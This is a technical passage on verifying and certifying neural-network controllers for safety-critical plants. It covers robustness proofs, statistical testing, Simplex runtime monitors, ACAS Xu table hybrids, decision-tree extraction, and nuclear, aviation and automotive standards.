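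The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP is of this kind. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 checks, while the next best tool solved nine. But the benchmark's plant model is a small neural network trained to imitate the motion of a quadrotor in two dimensions, so the proofs apply to the real aircraft only as far as the imitation is accurate. Engineers can allow for errors in a plant model by enlarging the disturbance ε, but they then have to justify the size of ε with measurements.

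### When the requirement exists only as examples

A proof needs a written property, and writing it takes several people. According to Fink and colleagues, a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, and a formal methods specialist encodes it for the tool. They usually have to repeat these steps because each field uses different terms.

Even a clear requirement may be impossible to express in the tool's language. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scalability and the limited range of properties that tools can express as current challenges. Researchers who check networks for power grids needed sines and cosines in their requirements, which the competition's format did not support, so they added the calculation to the network as extra layers. This works, but the added layers become part of the specification, and a mistake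 in them would make the proof worthless.

Verification is harder when nobody can write the requirement down. No formula defines the set of images that contain a pedestrian, which is why engineers train a network on labelled examples. For such networks, researchers most often prove local robustness. If x0 is an example with a known label, the network must give the same label to every input x that differs from x0 by at most ε in each value.

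Local robustness is useful against sensor noise, but proofs of it cover very little of the input space. Suppose a network has five inputs between −1 and 1, and engineers prove robustness around 1,000 examples with ε = 0.05. Each proof covers 0.05^5 of the input space, so together they cover at most 0.03%. The share is far smaller for images. Forsberg and colleagues consider images of 512 × 512 pixels with 2^24 possible colours per pixel, which gives 2^6,291,456 possible images. Robustness proofs also don't measure the quality of the labels or cover images unlike the examples. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Robustness can be proved only around an image that the network already classifies correctly, so no proof can cover the other 40%.

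Partial requirements are often more valuable. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied a network that predicts motion on a highway. Nobody could specify the ideal manoeuvre for every situation, but the team could fully define one kind of mistake by requiring that the network never suggest moving right when another vehicle is there.

Monotonicity is another such rule. An engineer may not know the right valve command for every temperature, but knows that a faster fall in temperature should never open the valve further. At normal temperature, the controller's command rises from 0 to 1 as x2 goes from 0 to −1, so checking this rule alone exposes the fault. Real networks break such rules too. In a new VNN-COMP benchmark with 50 monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample every time.

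Engineers can also compare the network with a simpler model. One benchmark takes a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images and checks whether its output stays within a stated distance of a set of linear formulas. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted the other. The linear formulas are much easier to review than the network, and the proofs limit how far the two can differ. But the camera images come from a second neural network, so the proofs cover only the scenes that the second network can generate.

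Forsberg and colleagues argued in 2020 that a network's function can be described only statistically. The claim now seems too strong for small controllers with measured inputs, where tools can prove or refute rules for whole regions of the input space. It still holds for recognising objects in images, because the main requirement is available only as examples.

### Statistical testing

A statistical argument needs no formula for the correct behaviour, only a way to judge each result. Suppose a protection system fails with probability p each time the plant demands its action. The chance that it survives n independent demands without failure is (1 − p)^n. If the system passes all n tests, engineers can claim with 99% confidence that its failure probability is at most p, provided that

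(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.01

For p = 10^−4, this requires about 46,000 demands. The table gives other values, with the testing time if each simulated demand takes ten minutes.

| Failure probability to support | Failure-free demands at 99% confidence | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 459 | 3 days |
| 10^−3 | 4,603 | 1 month |
| 10^−4 | 46,050 | 11 months |
| 10^−5 | 460,515 | 9 years |

The modest claim that a backup system fails once in a hundred demands is easy to support. Supporting stronger claims soon requires many simulators running in parallel.

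The method applies equally to learned and hand-written programs, because it doesn't depend on how a program works inside. But its assumptions are hard to meet. The tests have to represent real demands in realistic proportions, which is difficult for accidents that have never happened. The tests also have to be independent. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so running one test 46,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once. Slight variations on one recorded accident add little, and training data should not count at all.

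The tester must also be able to recognise a wrong result. This may be simple in a full simulation, where the tester can see whether the temperature passed 60 °C, but a single output, such as a valve command of 0.5, may be impossible to judge without a requirement to compare it with.

If a failure occurs during the tests, engineers could in principle accept it and extend the series to about 66,000 demands, but in practice they would correct the program. The earlier results would then belong to a different program. After a small correction to hand-written code, engineers might argue that most of those results still apply. Retraining can change every weight, so the count of demands would normally restart from zero.

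The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software advises caution about claims of failure probabilities below 10^−4. More testing cannot show whether such a claim is correct if the simulator omits a type of accident that happens in real use. Suppose that one real demand in 1,000 comes from a type of accident that the test designers did not think of, and that the controller always fails in it. The true failure probability is then at least 10^−3. A simulator that never produces this accident could run 46,000 or 460,000 demands without a failure and support a claim that is too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

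## Conventional code around, or in place of, the learned model

Engineers who cannot verify a learned controller well enough can design the system to depend on it less. They can let the network operate the plant while a simple, verified program protects the plant, or they can use the network only during development and run the plant with a table or decision tree derived from the network. In both cases, the restrictions on execution apply mainly to conventional code.

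### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The learned controller normally operates the plant, and a safe controller, simple enough to verify, can take over at any time. In each cycle, the monitor checks the plant's state and selects which controller's command goes to the actuators. Engineers first proposed the design as a way to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

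Only the monitor, the safe controller and the code that connects them to the plant need to meet the strict rules. This code can follow a single path by calculating the safe command in every cycle, evaluating the monitor's condition and selecting either the safe command or the network's. The network can run on Linux or a graphics processor, and its execution time doesn't need to be proven. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues add a watchdog that switches to the safe controller if the network's command is late or missing. They argue that developers can then leave the network out of certification.

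### When to switch

A state is recoverable if the safe controller can still keep the plant within its limits from there. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the plant is still in a recoverable state, because waiting until the plant reaches a limit may be too late.

Suppose that a temperature T must never exceed 60 °C and is rising at r degrees per second. Full cooling reduces r by 0.5 every second, so the temperature climbs another r²/(2 × 0.5) = r² degrees before it starts to fall. The state is recoverable if

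T + r² ≤ 60

At 53 °C and r = 2, the temperature would peak at 57 °C, so the plant is recoverable. But the monitor doesn't check again until the next cycle, say half a second later, and a switch may take another half second to reach the valve. If the network's worst command can raise r by 0.5 every second, the temperature reaches 55.25 °C and r reaches 2.5 before full cooling begins. Even with full cooling, the temperature then climbs another 6.25 degrees, to 61.5 °C.

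The monitor therefore has to look ahead:

1. It reads T and r.
2. It calculates T′ and r′, the values after one more cycle plus the switching delay, assuming the network's worst command throughout.
3. It checks whether T′ + r′² ≤ 60.
4. If so, the network keeps control for another cycle. Otherwise the monitor switches immediately.

Here T′ = T + r + 0.25 and r′ = r + 0.5, so the condition becomes

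T + r² + 2r + 0.5 ≤ 60

At 53 °C and r = 2, the left side is 61.5 and the monitor switches. Even if switching takes the full half second, the temperature peaks at 59.1 °C.

Each successful check ensures that the plant will still be recoverable if the next check fails. So if the plant starts in a recoverable state, the monitor never switches too late. This argument depends on a correct model of the plant and a limit on what the worst command can do, but not on the network's weights. Engineers could even let the network learn during operation, which would be unacceptable if it performed the safety function itself. Nesti and colleagues list training on the physical system among the benefits of their design.

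### Two controllers on one chip

Nesti and colleagues ran both parts on a single chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer's processor cores, memory and devices among several operating systems. They gave the safe part sole access to the motors, so a fault or attack on the network's side could affect the plant only through the commands it sent.

They built two systems, a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright and a small rover that drives along a corridor:

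| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Control cycle | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Network | One hidden layer, 769 parameters | Two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each |
| Operating system of the safe part | Small real-time system | Reduced version of Linux |
| Safe controller | Weighted sum of four deviations | Speed limits, then a stop |
| Disturbances tried | A push | A thrown box and a simulated attack |

The researchers calculated an instability index from the pendulum's two angles and their speeds. Values below 1 indicate states from which the safe controller can recover. After a push, the network moved the pendulum towards instability, and the monitor switched to the safe controller before the pendulum fell. The network regained control only when the index dropped below 0.1.

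In 10,000 measurements, calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds and the switching logic took at most 3.1 microseconds. Sending the state to the network, running it and returning the command took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest run finished 0.02 milliseconds before the end of the cycle. If a command came later than that, the pendulum should still not fall, because the monitor also checks whether a new command has arrived.

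However, the monitor checked only the present state. The researchers acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires predicting the state one step ahead, but they omitted this prediction because time and computing resources were limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They never saw the omission cause a failure, and they found no unrecoverable states when they tested points on the edge of the estimated region while varying the model's parameters by 5%. This is good experimental evidence, but it is weaker than the guarantee that Simplex can provide.

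The rover's monitor uses distances from a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. As an obstacle gets closer, the safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In the simulated attack, an outside program doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls and it completed the course without a collision. More than 99% of communication round trips between the two parts finished within 10 microseconds.

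The rover's protection is weak at the sides. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the side zones small to avoid unnecessary stops. They considered this acceptable because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed this limit. A speed limit in the safe part of the software would fix this. The safe part also ran Linux and a large robotics package, mainly because sensor drivers were available for them, so it would not meet the restrictions on execution.

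### Objections to Simplex

The monitor relies on measurements, which may be wrong. If the temperature reading can be off by 0.5 °C and the rate by 0.2, the monitor has to add these amounts to the measured values. At a measured rate of 2, it must then switch at 49.8 °C instead of 51.5 °C. A known error therefore reduces the operating range but not safety. The problem is more serious when a neural network estimates the state from camera images, because engineers may be unable to bound its error. Xu and colleagues treat a wide range of possible states as a safety risk even if the plant happens to stay on course. Where possible, the monitor should have simple sensors of its own.

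The recoverable region may also be so small that the learned controller rarely gets to act. Biondi and colleagues warn that an overly cautious monitor could make the learned controller useless. A stronger safe controller enlarges the region. If full cooling lowered r by 1 per second instead of 0.5, the monitor in the example could wait until 54.6 °C instead of 51.5 °C.

Engineers can also provide several safe controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates the safe region for the current situation and switches between safe controllers during recovery. In path-following tests with mobile robots, the system stayed safe when faults were injected and when a learned controller was driving. But engineers have to verify more controllers and the switches between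 them.

Switching between controllers can itself disturb the plant. Suppose a plant has two deviations, x and y. In each cycle, controller A sets x to twice the old y and y to zero, while controller B sets y to twice the old x and x to zero. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two cycles. But if they alternate, starting with B at x = 1 and y = 0, the larger deviation doubles every cycle.

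Requiring a clear improvement before the network can return, as with the pendulum's thresholds of 1 and 0.1, makes such alternation less likely. A correct look-ahead check also keeps the alternation from becoming dangerous, because the monitor switches to the safe controller before the plant becomes unrecoverable and keeps that controller running for as long as necessary. Switching could still make the plant oscillate within its limits and wear out a valve. A safety filter is an alternative that adjusts the network's command instead of replacing it. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters need online optimisation and can cause chattering, or rapid changes in the command.

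Camera perception is the hardest case because no simple program can recognise everything in an image. If a network overlooks a pedestrian, a monitor that depends on the same network cannot detect the mistake. Different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail in the same way, so engineers can give the monitor a sensor whose data need no neural network to interpret. The rover's monitor used only LiDAR, which measures distances directly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex architecture to perception itself and lets the learned and safe parts cooperate.

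This works for detecting obstacles, but a distance sensor cannot detect a traffic light's color. Stopping under uncertainty is possible for a rover but not for an aircraft in flight. For learning-based systems too complex to verify completely, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still proposes using Simplex to protect them during operation, with testing to help set the monitor's thresholds. A threshold based on tests provides weaker evidence of safety than a calculated recoverable region, but it may be the best available for cameras.

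### ACAS Xu with a table as backup

For ACAS Xu, engineers have a table with the intended advisory for every listed situation, so they can check the network's answers in advance instead of monitoring the state of the aircraft. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a hybrid of networks and tables on this basis.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the researchers divided a reduced version of the problem, with fixed aircraft speeds, into 304,000 boxes of similar situations. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's advisories agreed with the table. If the proof failed, they stored the table's entries for that box. In operation, the program first checks whether the situation falls into a stored box. If it does, the program uses the stored entries; otherwise, it runs the network. In the two best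 versions, the networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, so the stored entries took only 162 and 39 kilobytes, respectively.

A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, developed a certification argument for the hybrid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* then built two open-source versions for simplified collision-avoidance systems. It tested the networks at every point of the table and stored each point they got wrong. In the horizontal system, 40 networks gave the right advisory at 99.65% of about 2.15 million points, leaving some 7,500 exceptions. The networks and exceptions together take 4.8 megabytes. The vertical system needs 223 megabytes, almost all of it for exceptions, though the researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce this to about 20 megabytes.

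With this method, a poor network makes the program larger because it needs more exceptions, but the combined answers still match the table. The guarantee applies at the table's points, and the program rounds every other situation to the nearest point. The 2021 proofs covered whole boxes, including the situations between points. The researchers estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have over a billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in their horizontal system. They also store the exceptions in a search tree, so the program's execution path can vary with the input.

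High average agreement can hide errors where they matter most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the original ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of situations where it requires a turn.

A controller can match the tables and still be unsafe. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had used for the networks, and found that the tables violate four. The properties may be too strict, or the tables may contain mistakes. A hybrid that reproduces the tables exactly would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

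### Replacing the network with a table or diagram

If a network has few inputs, engineers can calculate its outputs in advance and install only the results. A table for the valve controller with steps of 0.01 in both inputs has 201 × 201 = 40,401 entries. A program that checks every entry against the written requirements would find 5,050 that wrongly open the valve when the plant is not too warm and its temperature is falling. Engineers can set these entries to zero without affecting the others, whereas fixing the same fault by changing a weight raised the command elsewhere. But a table with five inputs at the same resolution would need about 330 billion entries.

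Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables without using a network. They wrote each situation as 30 bits and built a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions about these bits in which identical parts appear only once. Neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory, so the chart has many identical parts that can be shared. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to less than 3, and the program gives the same advisory as the original table for every entry.

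The C code for the diagram is about 1.5 million lines long, far too long to review by reading, but the researchers checked it against every entry of the tables. On four small computers, one evaluation took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, and the longest measured times ranged from 0.19 to 5.8 milliseconds. On programmable logic, no measured evaluation took longer than 2.2 microseconds. The researchers did not prove an upper bound on the execution time.

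The diagrams store only the best advisory, without the scores needed to combine threats from several intruders, so they work only for a single intruder. With one intruder, the network seems unnecessary for ACAS Xu. Most learned controllers have no complete table to compress, though, so engineers have to extract simpler rules from the network itself.

### Extracting a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a network. It works as follows:

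1. The trained network controls a simulated plant, and the program records the situations and the network's actions.
2. The program trains a tree on these examples.
3. The tree controls the plant, and the program records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. The program adds these examples to the collection and trains a new tree.
5. After many repetitions, the program keeps the tree that performs best.

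The tree has to control the plant during extraction because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided. If the tree learned only from the network's runs, it would have no examples of how to recover.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is costly. For each situation s, it calculates

weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if the controller takes action a first and the network then resumes control. If the network's action leads to a total reward of 100 and the worst alternative gives 99, the weight is the difference, 1. If the worst alternative gives 0, the weight is 100, and the program picks that situation 100 times as often for training. The tree can therefore be inaccurate where the choice hardly matters, which keeps it small.

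In the video game Pong, with seven measurements as inputs instead of the image, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that matched the network's perfect score. An earlier method without these weights needed 7,967 nodes. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues also proved properties of some trees. In a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall, the ball's movement and a 31-node tree are both piecewise linear, so a solver could analyse them together. The researchers used it to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. It found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball.

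The original network did not fail in this situation, so the extraction had probably introduced the fault. Measuring the average loss of performance would not have revealed it, because the tree had earned a perfect score in 50 test games. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one node that chooses a safer action in the affected region, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

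The results for cart-pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, were more limited. A tree with three nodes earned a perfect reward, and the solver proved that the pole stays up, but only for ten steps and with a simplified model of the motion. Neither this kind of tree nor the network was stable, so the pole did not necessarily return to upright. The researchers could prove stability near upright only for another tree, which they extracted from a conventional controller.

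When VIPER appeared, fast verification was a strong argument for trees. Calculating how much the inputs could change before the Pong tree's action changed took less than three seconds per situation. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on similar problems for a network, and did not finish one within an hour. Network verifiers have since improved greatly, so this advantage matters less for small controllers. Trees are still easier to repair, and a small one is easier to review.

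Large trees lose much of this benefit. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person cannot follow the calculations of a deep VIPER tree, although a program can list the rules behind any of its decisions. Some trees may also be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not achieve the best balance between size and performance. If a tree has a constant command at each leaf, its output also jumps when an input crosses a threshold. This is acceptable for choosing left or right, but smooth valve control would need many leaves or a formula at each one.

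### Control code drafted by a language model

A language model can also write a control program directly, for example in Structured Text. The model runs only during development, and the plant executes ordinary code with no trained weights. Developers can trace each line to a requirement, measure test coverage and calculate a worst-case execution time, as they would for handwritten code.

A program written by a language model has to meet the same rules as any other, but engineers have to verify each one individually because the model may produce different code for the same request. They can qualify a conventional code generator once because it translates the same diagram in the same way every time. Engineers should also derive the tests from the requirements, independently of the model. If the model misreads "open the valve above 60 °C" as "below 60 °C" and also writes the tests, the incorrect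 program may pass all of them.

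## What regulators and AI-specific standards accept

Nuclear regulators have mostly applied the rules for conventional software to learned controllers unchanged, while the aviation industry is developing new objectives for software that comes from training. As of late 2026, neither approach makes it easy to get approval for a neural network that performs a safety function of the highest class.

### The Common Position on AI

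The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software deals with AI in a few sentences. It lists robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence, including machine learning, as examples of new technology, and says that its positions and recommended practices "remain applicable" to them. None of the 26 chapters in its Common Position is devoted to machine learning.

This is not approval of AI in reactors. The task force assumed that digital technology is often unavoidable and deliberately did not discuss whether it is appropriate. It also warns that meeting its requirements may not be sufficient. A learned controller therefore gets no exemption or special route. Building the network in programmable logic would not change that, because the task force counts programmable logic as software.

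### A learned protection function

Suppose a plant's operator wants to use a neural network to decide when to shut down the reactor. The operator and the regulator must first agree on a safety demonstration plan, which states what evidence the operator will produce, when, and how it will support the claim of safety. The task force expects evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. For a neural network, the process evidence would presumably include how engineers collected and labelled the training data.

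A small feedforward network with frozen parameters can satisfy most of the coding rules. The rules on development tools are harder to meet. The task force defines a transformation tool as a program, such as a compiler, that turns one work product into another, usually more detailed one. A training program arguably qualifies, since it turns examples into weights. Developers must analyse what faults a transformation tool could introduce. To use its output without further review, they need a special justification, including evidence that the tool preserves the meaning of its input.

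A compiler can in principle meet that condition because the source program and the machine code should do the same thing, but a training program can't because its examples don't define what the network should do in situations they don't cover. Developers would therefore still need tests or proofs of the whole network.

The task force also warns that faults from tools may lead to common cause failures, in which several redundant channels fail for the same reason. Four protection computers with identical weights share every mistake from training. Training four networks separately would give them different weights, but they may still fail together if their training data all omit the same type of accident.

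If the plant buys a trained network, the rules for pre-existing software apply. In a safety system, such software needs the same analysis and review as new software. If its specification is missing, developers have to reconstruct it by reverse engineering, which is feasible for a library of mathematical functions but hardly for a large network. Developers must also show that the functions they do not need cannot interfere with the ones they do. It is hard to see how they would separate the two in an image network that recognises a thousand kinds of object when the plant needs only one.

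The task force accepts third-party certification as supporting evidence, but not as a safety demonstration, because a certificate is not specific to the plant. A certificate also loses much of its value if the installed version differs from the certified one. Retraining creates such a difference, so a supplier's certificate for the old weights would be weak evidence for the retrained ones.

### A learned controller in a lower class

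The statement about AI does not widen the Common Position's scope, so it does not settle which of the rules apply to a network that regulates cooling water flow in normal operation. A separate protection system could catch such a network's failures.

That protection has limits, because a bad controller triggers the protection system more often. Suppose the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the controller upsets the plant once a year, both will fail together about once in 10,000 years, but if it upsets the plant once a week, that becomes about once in 200 years. A regulator therefore has reason to ask how often a learned controller will trigger the protection system, even when the controller has no safety function of its own.

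In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out non-binding principles. The regulators suggest judging an AI system by the consequences of its failure and by how much autonomy it has. A program that searches maintenance records for an engineer scores low on both, while a network that shuts down a reactor by itself scores high on both. Whether an algorithm is acceptable could therefore depend on the role it is used in.

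### What nuclear operators use

Much of the interest in AI at American nuclear plants concerns documents. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) starts from the difficulty of finding the right item in the decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance that plants have accumulated. A search tool can mislead an engineer, but it does not send commands to a pump or valve. This is not enough evidence to conclude that every American plant keeps AI away from its controls.

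Research on reactor control is further along, though most of it is in simulation. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) compares a learned model with a PID controller that has one fixed gain. Each chose a control-rod movement to bring a simulated reactor to a requested power. In 95% of cases the learned model's error was at most about 1.3%, compared with about 22% for the PID controller.

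But the simulator's interface required a single calculation per manoeuvre, so the PID controller could not correct its error as it would in a plant, where it recalculates in every control cycle. The comparison therefore unfairly favours the learned model. It does show that proportional control has real difficulty with large power reductions, because the rods are already deep in the core and pushing them further has little effect.

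### The tests at Purdue

A learned model has also adjusted the power of a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test at PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University. The researchers first adjusted the power with a "digital control loop", apparently a conventional automatic controller. They then added a reinforcement learning model (one trained by trial and error), which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics.

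The system calculated how far to move an auxiliary control rod and sent the instructions from Idaho, using a cloud computer in Virginia. It smoothed small fluctuations in power without anyone at the reactor moving the rods by hand. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports the same order of events, so "automatic control" here covers two kinds of algorithm.

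Two months later, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) described a remote, automatic adjustment of reactor power at Purdue as the first in the United States. This is probably the demonstration announced in July, since the two descriptions match closely.

The test is evidence that a learned model can do ordinary control, but not that it can provide protection, because the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. Idaho National Laboratory says that this arrangement aligns with the NRC's requirements, since the new system works alongside the safety systems rather than replacing them. The separation also makes it tolerable to send commands through a cloud computer, where they could be delayed and a bound on the delay would be very difficult to prove. The laboratory gives no figures for the size of the power changes or the length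 of the test, so the result cannot support a claim about reliability.

A related project at the same reactor shows how engineers might combine learned and conventional parts. Chatzidakis (2026), who is associate director of PUR-1, describes a design for semi-autonomous control that works as follows:

1. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, identifies whether the reactor is starting up, shutting down or running steadily. Neural networks reconstruct the sensor readings to help detect anomalies.
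2. Fixed rules limit the control actions that the system may consider.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, forecasts the effect of each remaining action.
4. A fuzzy-logic system, which works with degrees instead of plain yes-or-no conditions, gives each forecast a score. The system rules out actions that exceed a safety constraint and selects the one with the highest score.

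The second and fourth steps both restrict the actions, but the fixed rules hold even if every network is wrong, while the final check depends on the forecast. If an action would really take the power to 104% of its permitted maximum and the transformer predicts 98%, the check allows the action. Errors like this are most likely in unusual conditions, for which training data are scarce. Chatzidakis names a shortage of abnormal data as a possible limit on detecting cyber attacks, and the same shortage could affect the forecasts. The project has its own funding, and no evidence shows that this design ran in the July test.

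### New objectives in aviation

The traceability that DO-178C requires depends on people deriving the design from the requirements. With a neural network, the training program produces the lowest level of the design. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE, notes that nobody can trace this part of the design directly to what the system is meant to do.

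A joint committee of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has worked on learned components in aviation since 2019. It is writing one standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It keeps the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware, and adds objectives for the learned components.

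The draft calls that part a machine learning constituent. It consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, and engineers collect evidence for it as a single unit. Including the data processing is sensible because engineers who assessed only the network would miss a mistake such as the valve controller's wrong scaling factor.

Instead of tracing each weight, developers set requirements at the system level for the constituent's performance, the quality of its data and the process that produces it. For the valve controller, these might look as follows:

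| Kind of requirement | Possible wording for the valve controller |
|---|---|
| System | The temperature never exceeds 60 °C |
| Performance | The command differs from a reference command by at most 0.05 in every region of the input space |
| Data | The examples include normal temperatures that are falling quickly |
| Process | Engineers test the network on data that they did not use for training |

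Full branch coverage missed the controller's fault. A team that wrote the data requirement above would probably have found it, because testers would have had examples of the situation in which the fault occurs. New objectives can therefore direct attention to areas where the old measures provide little information.

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a machine learning system as safe if it meets set performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. The ACAS Xu networks could have met a threshold for overall agreement with the tables, even though they matched them much less often when a turn was needed. Developers therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of dangerous situation, and they have to know in advance which kinds exist.

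Once the model is installed, the committee treats it as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's page, differs in tone and attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. That description fits training, but not a frozen network on suitable hardware.

### Which learned models the aviation draft covers

The first issue of the standard applies only to models that engineers train offline by supervised learning, that is, on examples with known answers, and that do not adapt in service. The five software levels run from A, the most critical, to E, and engineers cannot use the standard if the usual hazard assessment gives a level above C, or above the corresponding levels for ground systems. At level C, a failure would significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, but would not directly threaten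 the aircraft.

| Learned controller | Covered by the first issue? |
|---|---|
| Frozen network trained on labelled examples, level C or below | Yes |
| The same network at level A or B | No, because of the ceiling |
| Frozen network trained by reinforcement learning | No, the committee leaves it to a second issue |
| Network that keeps learning in service | No |
| Decision tree trained to imitate a network that learned by trial and error | Unclear |

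The last case matters because a method like VIPER looks like supervised learning, but its examples are only as good as the network that produced them, and the standard does not cover that network. An authority would probably want evidence that the network's actions were right, or that the tree is safe wherever its examples came from.

The ACAS Xu networks fit the rules on training, but whether the standard could cover them depends on the hazard assessment, which could easily place a collision-avoidance system above level C. A network that moves a control surface is even less likely to qualify if its failure could cause a crash.

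The standard was still a draft in EUROCAE's latest status update. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. Public comment ran from August to mid-September of that year (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee then planned a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June, but EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026 as the target. It expects reports with supporting information, example applications and an analysis of reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027. The first users may therefore have to work without official examples.

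### EASA and the FAA

The 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for evidence about data, training and the trained model. It sorts AI applications by how they share work with people. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works with a person in a team, and level 3 acts much more independently. The paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2. A controller that issues commands many times a second leaves a pilot no time to review them, so it would probably belong to level 3.

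In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI, again for levels 1 and 2. This was its first formal rulemaking proposal on the subject, and the agency planned a second to adapt the framework to particular parts of aviation. Developers can use the November proposal to prepare, but its wording may change after consultation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which no longer changes, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. Developers can assure learned AI before release with methods that build on existing ones, whereas learning AI would need assurance for as long as it operates. The FAA prefers to proceed gradually and gain experience with low-risk applications first. It also prefers to use industry standards where they exist, so its position depends partly on when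 ARP6983 is published.

### Standards for industry in general

ISO and IEC took a broader view in their technical report TR 5469, which appeared in January 2024. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Its main distinction is between three uses of AI, which put the burden of evidence in different places:

| Use of AI | Example | What needs the strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A network decides when to shut down a reactor | The network |
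| In equipment that conventional safety functions protect | A network balances a pendulum under a Simplex monitor | The monitor and the safe controller |
| In the development of a safety function | A language model drafts control code | The finished code |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. For class III technology, no known set of methods can make up the difference.

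The class depends on the available evidence as well as the algorithm. A decision tree small enough for a reviewer to read every rule may belong to class I. An ACAS Xu network could plausibly belong to class II, since mathematical proofs can replace part of the missing traceability. A language model that controls a plant directly would be hard to place outside class III. If verification tools improve, a network could move to a better class even if its weights stay the same.

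ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, to turn this description into requirements and guidance. It was still a draft in 2025. Until it is published, a company can use the classes to structure its argument, but it cannot claim to meet TR 5469 as it might claim to meet IEC 61508.

### Cars and machinery

The car industry has its own AI specification, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in unusual clothing fits ISO 21448 better, because no component is broken and the code may have no errors.

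Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage data sets throughout their life, build a safety argument, and monitor the system after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO uses when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready. ISO must later convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent conformity assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An outside body must examine the component's design or the manufacturer's quality system, or check each product. Manufacturers of many other machines may assess conformity themselves.

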